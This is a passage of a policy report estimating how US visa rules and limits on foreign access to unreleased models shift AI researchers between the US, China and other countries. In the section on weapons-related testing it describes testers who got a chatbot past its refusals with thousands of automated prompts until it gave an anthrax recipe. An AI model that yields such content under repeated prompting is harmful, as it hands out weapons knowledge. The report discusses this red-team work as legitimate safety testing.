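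## Visa limits and the researchers who never arrive

The three multipliers apply only to people who already live in the United States. If a consular officer in Guangzhou refuses a visa to a student with a doctoral place at Carnegie Mellon, no count of departures includes her. The PNAS study could not detect her either, because her first paper will list a Chinese or Canadian institution. Visa rules also take years to affect the number of trained researchers. Someone who lost a doctoral place in 2020 would have finished in about 2025, so the 2020 rules are only now starting to reduce that number.

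### The rules and whom they stop

| Measure | Does it depend on nationality? | Whom it stops | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 (May 2020) | Yes, Chinese nationals only | Graduate students and researchers with ties to certain Chinese institutions | In force, with no end date |
| Visa revocations announced in May 2025 | Yes, Chinese nationals only | Students with Communist Party ties or in "critical fields" | No sign of mass revocations |
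| $100,000 H-1B fee (September 2025) | No | New skilled workers recruited from abroad | Extended to September 2027, but blocked by courts |
| $103,265 H-1B fee (August 2026) | No | Most new H-1B workers at companies, including graduates of American universities | Proposed |

The White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) denies some Chinese nationals student (F) and exchange (J) visas for graduate study or research. It applies to those who have studied or worked at, or receive funding from, an institution that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, China's strategy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. Undergraduates, green-card holders and people in fields that would not help the strategy are exempt. A Pakistani engineer with a degree from the Harbin Institute of Technology can still get a visa that a Chinese classmate with the same degree would probably be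 denied.

The proclamation names no universities. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, a CSET study (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021), assumes that it covers 11 civilian universities with military links and all scientific and technical fields. Employment reports from these universities suggest that 2,847 of their 2019 graduates went straight to the United States for further study. After allowing for people who worked first or had other ties to the Chinese state, the study estimates that the proclamation would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 percent of the Chinese students starting American graduate programmes in these fields. About three-quarters of those blocked would be master's students.

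Far fewer cases have been documented. Caixin Global (2021) relayed a Chinese state media count of more than 500 refusals in about the first year, and Time reports that about 1,000 Chinese scholars had their visas revoked. These figures are compatible with the CSET estimate, which also includes students who never apply because they expect a refusal. Zwetsloot and his co-authors thought this might be the larger group. But they had little confidence in their range, and the American Council on Education told The PIE News that it understood the rule was affecting only a small number of graduate students. If consular officers read the proclamation narrowly, the true number could be well below 3,000.

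The rule can also affect people who are well into a degree. The PIE News describes a fifth-year doctoral student working on AI in transport who had lived in the United States since 2018. She visited her family in China, could not get a visa to return and had to continue her doctorate remotely. If she publishes from China, a database will record her as a scientist who left the United States.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, calculated that if "critical fields" included virtually all scientific and technical fields, the policy would affect more than 100,000 students from China and Hong Kong. But the number of Chinese students fell by only about 11,000 in the next academic year,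 and in August 2025 President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 of them. The law firm Steptoe reports that the government revoked more than 6,000 student visas in 2025, but these belonged to students of all nationalities, and officials cited overstays and breaches of the law.

The H-1B fee was a labour-market measure, which the administration justified as protection for American workers. It applied to every nationality, although Indians receive most H-1B visas and would have been the most affected. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, employers had to pay $100,000 for each new worker they brought from abroad, with "extraordinarily rare" exceptions. The fee did not apply to renewals or to most foreign students who moved from a student visa to an H-1B without leaving the country. A frontier developer could therefore hire a new foreign graduate from Stanford without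 paying the fee, but not a researcher living in Zurich. The fee would have deterred few such companies from hiring a researcher they badly wanted.

A judge in Washington upheld the $100,000 H-1B fee in December 2025, but one in Boston struck it down in June 2026 as a tax that Congress had not authorised. Ramesh (2026) reports in *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked* that a judge in Oakland also blocked it on September 30 and that the government is not collecting it. The proposed permanent version could matter more for AI. The Department of Homeland Security's draft rule, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), would charge $103,265 for every petition under the annual H-1B cap, including those for people with advanced American degrees. Universities are outside the cap, so companies would pay the fee.

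### Arrivals since 2025

The Institute of International Education counts foreign students every year in its Open Doors report. New enrolments fell 17.7 percent in the 2025–26 academic year, according to Nair's *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data* (2026). The total fell by only 2.7 percent, to about 1.15 million, because it includes recent graduates working on student visas under Optional Practical Training (OPT), whose number rose by about 41,500. Without them, the total fell 8.3 percent, according to *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

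Indian student numbers fell 6.5 percent and Chinese numbers 4.3 percent. Graduate student numbers fell more steeply, by 34.4 percent for India and 16.8 percent for China. 虎嗅网 gives the Chinese graduate figure next to a comparison with the peak year, so that figure may cover more than one year's decline. Across all countries, the number of students in mathematics and computing fell 6.3 percent. These subjects now account for 23.3 percent of Chinese students in the United States, about 59,000 people.

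The decline continued in autumn 2026. A survey of 809 institutions found that the numbers of new international students and international graduate students had each fallen 15 percent from a year earlier. Alonso (2026) reports in *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* that the number on Optional Practical Training (OPT) fell for the first time in five years. Universities blamed visa applications, travel restrictions, costs and competition from other countries, according to UPI's *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026).

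Nationality-based security rules cannot explain most of this decline, because Proclamation 10043 does not apply to Indians, yet Indian numbers fell faster than Chinese numbers. More likely causes are the pause in student visa interviews in 2025, the stricter vetting that followed and doubts about finding work after graduation. The relative fall in Chinese doctoral enrolment that Flynn and colleagues measured after 2016 is better evidence of how hostility towards one country affects enrolment.

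Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, which covers AI specialists rather than students, found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. These figures imply that for every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the second-to-last year and 11 in the last. The last year's drop is much steeper than the fall in new students. Part of it may reflect delayed records, since people often update an online profile or publish from a new address months after moving. The decline is credible, but the 80 percent figure is too uncertain to use in a forecast.

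### Companies that hire abroad instead

A worker who cannot get a visa may still work abroad for the American company that wanted her. The economist Britta Glennon examined this in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024), using government data on American multinationals and their foreign affiliates. The annual H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, so she compared companies that had relied heavily on the visas with companies that had not. She also used later years when applications exceeded the cap and the government allocated visas by lottery. Because the lottery was random, differences in companies' later hiring abroad were unlikely to reflect differences in how fast they were growing.

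Both comparisons showed that companies short of visas employed more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. Glennon estimated that companies added about 0.4 foreign jobs for each H-1B position they could not fill, and the most globalised companies added about 0.9. If a large AI developer added jobs at the higher rate, 100 refusals would create about 90 jobs at its offices abroad. Some employers seem to be responding this way again. Pavithran reports in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has moved to expand in India as the immigration rules change.

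Glennon's ratios should not be applied to a rule on access to models. A company can avoid a visa limit by employing a researcher in Vancouver, but export controls could still apply to the researcher there. Glennon's sample also consisted mostly of ordinary skilled jobs, which are easier to move than work that depends on a few large research teams in San Francisco.

### A pipeline worked through

The number of researchers lost from each year's intake is the intake multiplied by the share barred, the share who would have finished their degrees and the share who would have stayed. Zwetsloot and his co-authors found that 10 percent of Chinese people who earned American doctorates in 2017, and had first degrees from China, came from the 11 universities. At that rate, if 1,000 Chinese students started AI-related doctorates in the United States each year, a rule like Proclamation 10043 would bar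 about 100 of them.

This example assumes that 80 percent of the missing students would have finished and that a doctorate takes five years. If 87 percent of those graduates would have stayed, as Chinese graduates did on average in earlier years, the country loses about 70 researchers from each intake. Five years after the rule begins, only the first missing class would have graduated, so the loss is 70. After ten years, six classes would have graduated, and the total loss is 418. About 2 percent a year would have left later anyway, which reduces the loss to roughly 400.

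| Case | Students lost each year | Researchers missing after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule bars 10 percent | 100 | 70 | 400 |
| Same rule, half the places go to equally good students who stay at the same rate | 50 | 35 | 200 |
| Same rule, and 15 percent of the other 900 are discouraged | 235 | 160 | 930 |
| Ban on all Chinese doctoral students | 1,000 | 700 | 4,000 |

The third case applies the 15 percent decline that Flynn and colleagues found to students the rule does not bar. This decline more than doubles the loss, so a government that counts only refusals could miss most of the effect. The calculation also leaves out the research the missing students would have done during their doctorates. In the first case, about 400 fewer doctoral students would be enrolled at any time from the fifth year on, ignoring dropouts, and doctoral students do much of the research in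 university laboratories.

For comparison, suppose 4,000 AI researchers of Chinese origin work in the United States and 2 percent normally leave each year. The central multiplier of 1.25 would add 20 departures a year, for a total of 100 after five years and 200 after ten. These extra departures are the larger loss at first, but by the tenth year the loss from graduates who never arrive in the first case is twice as large. If we also assume that one in ten of those graduates would have joined a frontier developer, those companies would have about 40 fewer researchers to hire after a decade.

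### Whether other students take the places

Defenders of visa limits can object that departments will fill the doctoral place with someone else. Strong computer science departments reject many capable applicants, and the number they admit depends mostly on funding and supervisors. If a student from Harbin cannot come, the department can admit one from Bangalore or Ohio. An American replacement is also more likely to stay in the country after graduating, which would compensate if they were somewhat less able.

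The remaining loss depends on how many places other students fill and how much research they do. If they fill 80 of 100 places and do 90 percent as much research on average, they make up for 72 of the missing students, leaving a net loss equivalent to 28 students. These figures could easily be right for a few top departments. They are less plausible for master's programmes, which often have room for anyone who qualifies and can pay, so a refused applicant usually means one student fewer.

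The enrolment figures show little replacement so far. Chinese and Indian student numbers together fell by about 35,000 in 2025–26, while numbers from all other countries rose by 3,442, about a tenth as much. Nair notes that eight countries sent record numbers, so some substitution is happening. But these figures are a poor test of a rule aimed at one country, because visa delays and costs discouraged students from other countries at the same time. The totals also mix doctoral students with undergraduates and do not show whether more Americans enrolled.

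It is harder to show that replacements are as able as the researchers who stayed away than to show that there are as many of them. Flynn and colleagues found that the fall was larger among students from top-ranked universities, so those who stayed away were probably stronger than average, and applicants from further down the list are less likely to match them. American-born scientists also did not fill the gap after the quota acts of the 1920s. Glennon's results are further evidence against full replacement, since companies that could easily have found equivalent workers at home would have had less reason to hire abroad, though lower wages abroad may explain some of that hiring.

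A direct test of replacement would use admissions records. Before 2020, some computer science departments drew many doctoral students from the 11 universities and others drew almost none. If the first group has since admitted as many students as before, and those students publish and find jobs as successfully, relative to students in the second group, as their predecessors did, then those departments have replaced the students they lost. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Until someone does, a reasonable middle assumption is that departments refill half the lost doctoral places, with a plausible range from a fifth to four-fifths.

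## Where AI researchers have gone so far

Most of the migration evidence above concerns scientists in general. Two studies from the Carnegie Endowment cover only AI researchers, and they seem to disagree. In December 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang reported that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. In September 2026, Carnegie's China centre reported that China had overtaken the United States as a workplace for leading AI researchers. China's share rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

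Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people over time, so they measured departures. The 2026 study compared authors at the 2022 NeurIPS conference with authors at the 2025 one. Its result depends mostly on who joined the field between those years, so a country's share can fall a lot even if few people leave.

### One hundred careers

Sheehan and Zhuang began with 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 whom the Paulson Institute had traced. Exactly 100 of them had a first degree from China and were studying or working at an American institution. By 2025, 10 of the 100 worked for Chinese companies or universities and three for institutions in other countries. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or postdoctoral posts.

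If the same share *d* leaves every year, then (1 − *d*)⁶ = 0.87, so about 2.3 percent leave each year, including about 1.8 percent who move to China. With only 13 departures, chance could have affected this estimate considerably, and the 95 percent range is roughly 1.3 to 3.9 percent a year.

The study assigned institutions to countries by headquarters, so a researcher who moved from Stanford to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed. Someone who left in 2020 and came back in 2024 would also count as having stayed. Both cases make the rate a little too low. But the 100 included doctoral students, who have to choose a new job when they graduate, so the rate for settled company staff may be lower than 2.3 percent.

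The 2.3 percent rate also comes from a disrupted period. The China Initiative was running for almost half of the six years, and the pandemic made moving difficult for part of them. The underlying rate was about 2.0 percent if the Initiative raised departures by the central multiplier of 1.25 for half the period, or about 1.8 percent if hostility had that effect for all six years. Multiplying 2.3 by 1.25 to predict the effect of a new measure therefore counts some of the effect of fear twice. This error is small compared with the uncertainty from a sample of 100.

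The 2026 study provides a much larger group to follow, with 10,280 authors, about 3,500 of whom worked in the United States. If 35 to 40 percent of those earned their first degrees in China, the group contains about 1,300 Chinese-origin researchers, and about 30 of them would leave in an ordinary year. A measure that doubled the rate would produce about 60 departures, while chance alone would very rarely raise the number above 42. One year of follow-up could therefore reveal an effect that no single company's records would show.

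### How China's share rose without an exodus

The shares of NeurIPS authors working in China and the United States could have changed as they did between 2022 and 2025 without any researcher moving, because the conference grew. It accepted 2,761 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo, and 5,823 in 2025. Suppose there were 1,000 authors in 2022, with 464 working in the United States and 271 in China. If they all stayed where they were and another 1,000 joined by 2025, 220 in the United States and 541 in China, the United States would have 684 of the 2,000 authors, or 34.2 percent, and China would have 812, or 40.6 percent. These percentages match the published shares for 2025.

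The real turnover was greater, because many authors from 2022 had no paper in 2025. Rough head counts still support the same conclusion. MacroPolo's sample averaged 4.66 authors per paper, which implies about 12,900 authors for the whole 2022 conference.

| Where authors worked | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6,000 (46.4%) | 8,800 (34.2%) |
| China | 3,500 (27.1%) | 10,400 (40.6%) |
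| All countries | 12,900 | 25,677 |

The number of leading researchers in the United States rose by nearly half while the country's share fell by 12 percentage points. The 2022 total is probably too high, since it counts people with several papers more than once. A lower total would make the American increase larger.

Departures from the United States explain very little of the increase in the number of authors in China. About 2,300 of the 6,000 researchers in the United States in 2022 had first degrees from China. If 2.3 percent of them left each year, about 155 would have left by 2025, some 120 of them for China. The number of authors in China rose by about 6,900 over the same period, so these returns account for less than 2 percent of the increase. A departure rate five times as high would still account for less than a tenth.

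Most of the increase came from people who took their first degree in China and stayed or soon came back. In 2019, 37 percent of authors with Chinese first degrees worked for Chinese institutions. The share working in China was 57 percent in 2022 and 69 percent in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. China also produces more new graduates, with about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees awarded in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, 凤凰网 reports. Students make up 47 percent of China's active AI researchers, compared with about 30 percent in the West, according to Digital Science figures in The Economist.

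Another figure from The Economist suggests a larger return to China. Among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share working in China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. But this group includes people who studied anywhere outside China, and many may have gone home straight after graduating, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 had already published at NeurIPS from an American institution. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 70 percent of the AI researchers around him stayed and the rest went back. One student's impression is weak evidence, but it is consistent with new graduates returning much more often than established researchers.

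The 4-point rise in the Chinese share of authors working in the United States would also be surprising if many Chinese researchers had been leaving. But part of the rise may come from American companies publishing less, if the researchers who stopped publishing were less likely to be Chinese than those who continued.

The study's ratio of 30 to 1 between the United States and China, down from 46 to 1 in 2022, compares Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with American-origin researchers in China. It excludes Chinese researchers who went home. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) instead presents it as 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States for every researcher who "made the reverse move".

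The other is a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures closely match the number of sampled authors working in each country minus the number who took a first degree there. They therefore count moves made over whole careers, including arrivals in 1995, rather than migration in 2025.

The study also came too early to show the effect of the newest American measures. Experts cited by IANS warn that many of the researchers in the sample probably decided to study or work in America several years ago. Most students who chose another country after the 2025 visa changes will publish their first important papers after the study.

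### What DeepSeek's author lists can show

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American developers in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had been only at Chinese institutions and 49 had been at an American one. Most of those 49 had spent just one year in the United States.

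In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added two later papers and brought the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 authors with available affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had careers only in China. Eighty had some American affiliation, and most of them were now in China. Among authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 percent had ended up in China.

The study starts with people who worked on DeepSeek's models, so its 70.3 percent is not a return rate. Suppose American universities train 1,000 Chinese AI researchers, and DeepSeek hires 20 of those who return to China. A study of DeepSeek would find the same 20 people, all in China, whether 100 or 900 of the 1,000 had returned. A return rate has to count everyone who could have returned, including those who stayed in the United States.

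Zegart and Johnston write that researchers trained in the United States "are not retained". That is true of most of the US-trained researchers they found, but not of Chinese AI researchers in general. Most of those in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample stayed in the United States. The update found that a longer stay in the United States did not predict who remained there. That finding can't be generalized to Chinese AI researchers either, and it rests on only 13 people who had spent at least five years in the country.

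The affiliations are unreliable too. Both Hoover studies use the kind of author profiles that often merge people with the same name. The 2025 paper took its profiles from OpenAlex, a free database of publications. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked OpenAlex against the publications of 2,700 scholars and found that it had difficulty separating people with identical names. They found three unrelated sets of institutions listed under one common Chinese name. The American affiliations that Zegart and Johnston list for DeepSeek's authors include a children's hospital and a fuel-cell company, both unlikely employers for people who build language models. Some of these authors may never have been to the United States, so the share with careers only in China could be higher than the studies report.

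The studies are better evidence that a strong Chinese developer can recruit mainly at home. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China. Some of them might have gone to America if visas had been easier to get, but an author list doesn't show this.

### China's offers and their limits

Chinese employers now openly recruit researchers abroad. Nikkei Asia reports that the TikTok owner ByteDance, the payments company Ant Group and the video platform Kuaishou had recruiting booths at NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego. ByteDance also has offices in San Jose and Seattle, so a researcher can join a Chinese company without leaving the United States.

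The Chinese government also offers money through its Qiming Plan, which aims to bring talented researchers home with salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous research grants and help with housing. That salary would attract few people from American frontier developers, where experienced researchers earn several times as much, but it could easily attract a postdoctoral researcher, especially one who wants a laboratory.

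Chinese companies can also offer work close to the frontier, which few could do in 2019. Damien Ma, who led Carnegie's 2026 study, described the country's AI industry as "formidable" in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance told Nikkei Asia that he could do frontier work in China too. He had also heard a rumour that Microsoft's researchers in Beijing could not use the same cloud services as their American colleagues, which made a Chinese employer seem better.

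China's main weakness is computing power. Sheehan and Zhuang write that the United States has much better access to the most advanced chips, and a researcher whose experiments need thousands of them may get less done in Beijing. Chinese developers are not far behind despite the shortage. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that has ranked alongside the flagship products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some returnees also complained to The Economist about long hours and fierce competition.

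China has introduced a visa for scientists and pays large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), but few researchers without Chinese roots have taken up these offers. Carnegie's percentages imply that only about 3 percent of the NeurIPS authors working in China took their first degree in another country (2 to 5 percent, allowing for rounding), and some of those will be Chinese citizens who went abroad to university. If an American rule pushed out a French or Indian researcher, that person would be unlikely to move to China.

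China also tries to keep its researchers from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told prominent AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Press reports the following month said some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people these limits cover.

Travel limits could raise or lower the share of Chinese graduates who work in China. They raise it when a researcher in Hangzhou who would have accepted an offer from Google cannot leave. They could lower it because a researcher in California may hesitate to accept a job in Hangzhou if she could lose the freedom to leave again. American employers may therefore keep some researchers who would otherwise have left, but hire fewer from China.

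### Britain, Canada, Singapore and the Gulf

Researchers who want to leave the United States but don't want to live in China have fewer large centres to choose from. The Economist counted leading researchers at NeurIPS 2025 by country, apparently using one lead author per paper.

| Country | Lead authors | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2,152 | 37% |
| United States | 1,810 | 31% |
| South Korea | 244 | 4% |
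| Britain | 230 | 4% |
| Singapore | 157 | 3% |
| Canada | 140 | 2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 28 | 0.5% |
| Saudi Arabia | 10 | 0.2% |

These numbers show where researchers work, not where those who leave go, but they give some idea of how many jobs each country could offer. Britain, Canada, Singapore and the two Gulf states together have 565 lead authors, less than a third of the American number. If 200 senior researchers left the United States in one year and all moved to Britain, they would nearly double the group already there.

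Singapore has improved fastest of these countries. Its two main universities rose from 25th and 29th among institutions for AI talent in 2022 to 13th and 16th in 2025. Chinese researchers can also live among many Mandarin speakers there and reach family in China within a few hours. Europe is losing ground by most of Carnegie's measures, although it became slightly more attractive as a place to work. Oxford and ETH Zurich dropped out of the list of top institutions, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* points out that no British university was among the ten where the most NeurIPS authors took their first degrees. These rankings count papers, so they reveal little about Google DeepMind, which publishes only part of its London staff's work.

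The Gulf states have so far attracted few leading researchers, at least by this measure. The United Arab Emirates has 28 lead authors, the same number as India. That is respectable for such a small country, but it means few experienced colleagues for anyone who moves there.

Most Chinese-origin researchers who leave the United States go to China. Of the 13 in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who left, 10 went there, as did about two-thirds of those who left in 2021 in the PNAS study of all sciences. A reasonable estimate is that 65 to 80 percent go to China. No comparable study has followed Indian, European or Canadian AI researchers in the United States. In Flynn and colleagues' study, most of the missing doctoral students, who never arrived in the United States, went to other English-speaking countries instead.

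### Moves between American employers

A researcher who dislikes one company's attitude to China can also move to another company in the same city. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had joined Anthropic in 2024, left for Google DeepMind in September 2025. That month Anthropic had stopped selling its services to Chinese-controlled companies and called China an adversarial nation. In a blog post, Yao attributed about 40 percent of his decision to his strong disagreement with the company's anti-China statements, though he thought most people at Anthropic would also disagree with those statements. He said the rest involved internal matters he could not discuss.

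Anthropic's policy restricted customers, not what its Chinese employees could do. By his own account, it still contributed to one of them leaving, because of what the company had said about China. Sheehan and Zhuang would have counted him as staying at an American institution, so studies of emigration don't count this kind of loss. It is hardly a loss for the United States, but it may be a significant one for a single company's safety or capabilities team. If a government rule covered every developer, researchers could not avoid it by changing companies.

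There has been some confusion with another researcher named Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to the Chinese company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist.

### Ambition, opportunity and security rules

Prominent researchers who return to China get more attention than those who stay in the United States. International Intrigue's *IS China winning the AI talent race?* mentions Guo-Jun Qi, a former IBM and Microsoft researcher who moved to China in 2025, and notes that Chinese state media have eagerly publicized such stories. Some prominent researchers have moved the other way. Kaiming He, who helped invent a network design that underlies most modern AI, did that work at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and is now a tenured professor at MIT.

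The best-documented individual case is that of Yang Zhilin, and it suggests ambition as a motive for returning to China. Yang finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, two years faster than usual. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), Apple wanted to hire him and he could have taken a postdoctoral post at Stanford or MIT. He went back to China, and his supervisor remembers him saying that he would regret it for life if he did not try to start a company. He founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Ambition alone does not explain why he chose Beijing, because he could have started a company in California, as did three of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who stayed in the United States.

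The other returnees in that group also did well. Of the ten, two founded companies, two took senior positions at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. This is consistent with people returning for better jobs than they could get in America, but also with fear driving them out, because able people with American doctorates would find good jobs in China either way.

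The Economist interviewed young Chinese researchers who had recently moved home or gone back and forth. They mentioned a strong job market, interesting opportunities and being near their families. Some still thought the American research environment was better. People who chose to move may prefer to describe the move as an opportunity rather than an escape, and those now in China may not want to criticize either country to a foreign newspaper.

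There is also plenty of evidence that security measures make life in America less pleasant for Chinese researchers. Some told Metz and Tan that they were wary of travelling abroad because American officials might not let them back in. Several told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had taken and searched their own or their friends' devices. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress had asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China. No visa rule required Purdue to do this, but the university was worried about politicians. The withdrawals probably changed more careers in a few weeks than the ten returns in Sheehan and Zhuang's study did in six years.

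Where the 13 people who left the United States went is a rough test of whether American suspicion drove them out or China attracted them. Someone driven out by suspicion, with no particular wish to live in China, could go to Toronto, London or Singapore, but only three of the 13 went to a third country. This suggests that jobs, family or language in China mattered to most of them. However, 13 people are far too few to settle the question, and visas and language make it harder to move to a third country.

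For established researchers, opportunity and family probably explain more of the departures than security rules do. The departure rate stayed low through the China Initiative and the pandemic, when the pressure to leave was strong but frontier work in China was scarce. Rules matter more to students, who need a visa before they can start and can more easily choose another country. Carnegie's 2026 study attributes the growing number who stay at home to both tighter visas and China's booming job market, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. The share staying in China rose by about 20 points from 2019 to 2022, when new visa limits, the pandemic and a growing Chinese industry coincided, and by another 12 points over the next three years.

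The two motives also strengthen each other. In 2019, a frightened researcher in California who wanted to keep training the best models had almost nowhere else to go. By 2026, several Chinese companies could offer similar work. Estimates of how people reacted to hostility between 2016 and 2021 may therefore understate how many would leave if the United States imposed an equally frightening measure today.

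## How safety researchers differ from capabilities researchers

No study has measured how nationality rules move AI safety researchers between countries. Sheehan and Zhuang followed the careers of a hundred AI researchers of all kinds. Eighty percent of MATS alumni work in safety or security, but that figure includes jobs in any country. An analyst therefore has to infer any difference between safety and capabilities researchers from what is known about their jobs.

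If foreign researchers were banned from using unreleased models, some would lose their roles, and some of those would then emigrate. Safety researchers could need unreleased models less often than capabilities researchers and still leave at a similar rate, if those who lost their roles were more likely to emigrate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban covers 100 foreign researchers of each kind. If 90 of the capabilities researchers lose their roles and 20 percent of those emigrate, 18 leave. If 50 of the safety researchers lose their roles and 40 percent of those emigrate, 20 leave.

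### Employers and access to models

A capabilities researcher who wants to train frontier models can work at a few American companies, a few Chinese ones or Google DeepMind in London, and at very few other places. Safety jobs are more spread out. In the 2025 census, about 260 of 620 technical positions (42 percent) were at organisations based outside the United States, more than half of them British. This should make safety researchers more likely to leave America, because they can do so without leaving their field or moving to China. But the small number of posts limits the effect. If 50 foreign safety researchers moved to Britain in one year, employers there would need about a third more positions than the census found.

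The need for unreleased models varies more among safety researchers than among capabilities researchers. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. They need a model's weights, but not always the newest model's, and they can download the weights of many good models. A September 2026 article in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, describes China as open-sourcing its best models. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find ways around its safeguards, usually need the model a company is about to release. A ban would end most of a red-teamer's work but leave much of an interpretability researcher's work legal.

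Safety researchers are less likely than capabilities researchers to need unreleased models, so a ban on foreign nationals' access to those models would displace a smaller share of them. But work that doesn't depend on one company's models is easier to continue abroad. An interpretability researcher can carry on the same project in London on rented chips, while a capabilities engineer who leaves a company loses access to its training cluster.

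### Visas, pay and motives

Many safety researchers enter the field through fellowships that last only weeks or months. A foreign fellow in Berkeley on a J-1 exchange visa soon needs another job, another sponsor and often another visa. She may have to choose a country two or three times in three years, while an engineer can normally stay that long on a single H-1B. The multiplier of 1.25 came from data on new graduates, so it may fit young safety researchers better than settled company staff. MATS also runs in London, where a newcomer who avoids California can start a safety career.

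Pay deters capabilities researchers from moving more than it deters most safety researchers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that staff below the senior leaders at Britain's AI Security Institute earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. A capabilities researcher earning $2 million would give up nine-tenths of that income to work there, while someone earning $200,000 at a Berkeley non-profit would give up almost nothing. Safety researchers at frontier developers can be as well paid as their capabilities colleagues and may hold the same stock, so the pay difference should make departures more likely mainly among safety researchers at non-profits and universities. The Star also reports that many of the institute's workers gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, but it doesn't say how many people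 chose to keep such packages.

Moral reasons for choosing an employer probably affect where safety researchers go more than how many leave. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic from employees who reportedly fear that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. An employee with that fear could resign or stay because only insiders can test those models. A ban on her access to the models would remove that reason for staying. A capabilities engineer who loses access might happily work on a search engine, but someone who took her job to prevent a catastrophe might prefer a lower-paid safety job abroad. This difference may be small, because capabilities researchers have principles too, as Yao Shunyu's departure from Anthropic showed.

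### Country of origin

Chinese foreign persons probably make up a smaller share of safety researchers than of capabilities researchers, so a rule aimed only at China would affect less of the safety field. A rule covering all foreign persons would affect similar shares of both groups, but more of the safety researchers could leave. A British or Canadian researcher can go home without a visa and look for work with safety employers there.

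Indian researchers have less reason to return home, because although India has a government AI safety institute, it has few leading AI researchers. They would also need a visa to take a safety job in Britain.

Most Chinese-origin AI researchers who leave America go to China, where capabilities jobs are far more common than safety jobs. This probably makes Chinese safety researchers less likely to leave than Chinese capabilities researchers. Safety researchers who do return may also have to change fields. CMLKevin and Sun, who run a safety community in China, write in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (2026) that company employees told them project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities.

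### Weapons-related testing

Some safety work can be restricted even without a new rule. The Star describes four experts in London trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe. Such tests show a developer whether its safeguards work, but a test that gets past them also gives the tester dangerous information.

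If a tester is a foreign person, giving her a model's answer could count as a deemed export. An answer copied from a textbook would not count, but testers particularly want to know whether a model can provide information that people could not find in print. Answers containing such information are the most likely to be controlled.

Just Security points out that a developer can't always know in advance whether a model's answer will count as technology under the EAR or as weapons data under ITAR. Companies in other industries can classify a file before deciding who may open it, but an AI developer has to choose its testers before the model writes the text they will see. The developer might apply for a licence for a Canadian tester, but the ITAR policy on Chinese nationals would probably force it to exclude a Chinese tester.

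Capabilities researchers could get the same weapons-related answers from the same internal model, but they have no reason to ask for them. Weapons-related testers are therefore the most likely to lose work first, and Chinese testers are the most likely to lose it completely. Few of them should have to emigrate, because Just Security expects developers to exclude people from this kind of test rather than from models generally. A tester could move to a team that studies deception, for example, though this would be harder for a biologist hired for their knowledge of pathogens than for a programmer.

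A safety researcher who moved to London would not necessarily get freer access. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced that it had tightened security around its own evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

### Safety posts in Britain, Canada, Singapore and Europe

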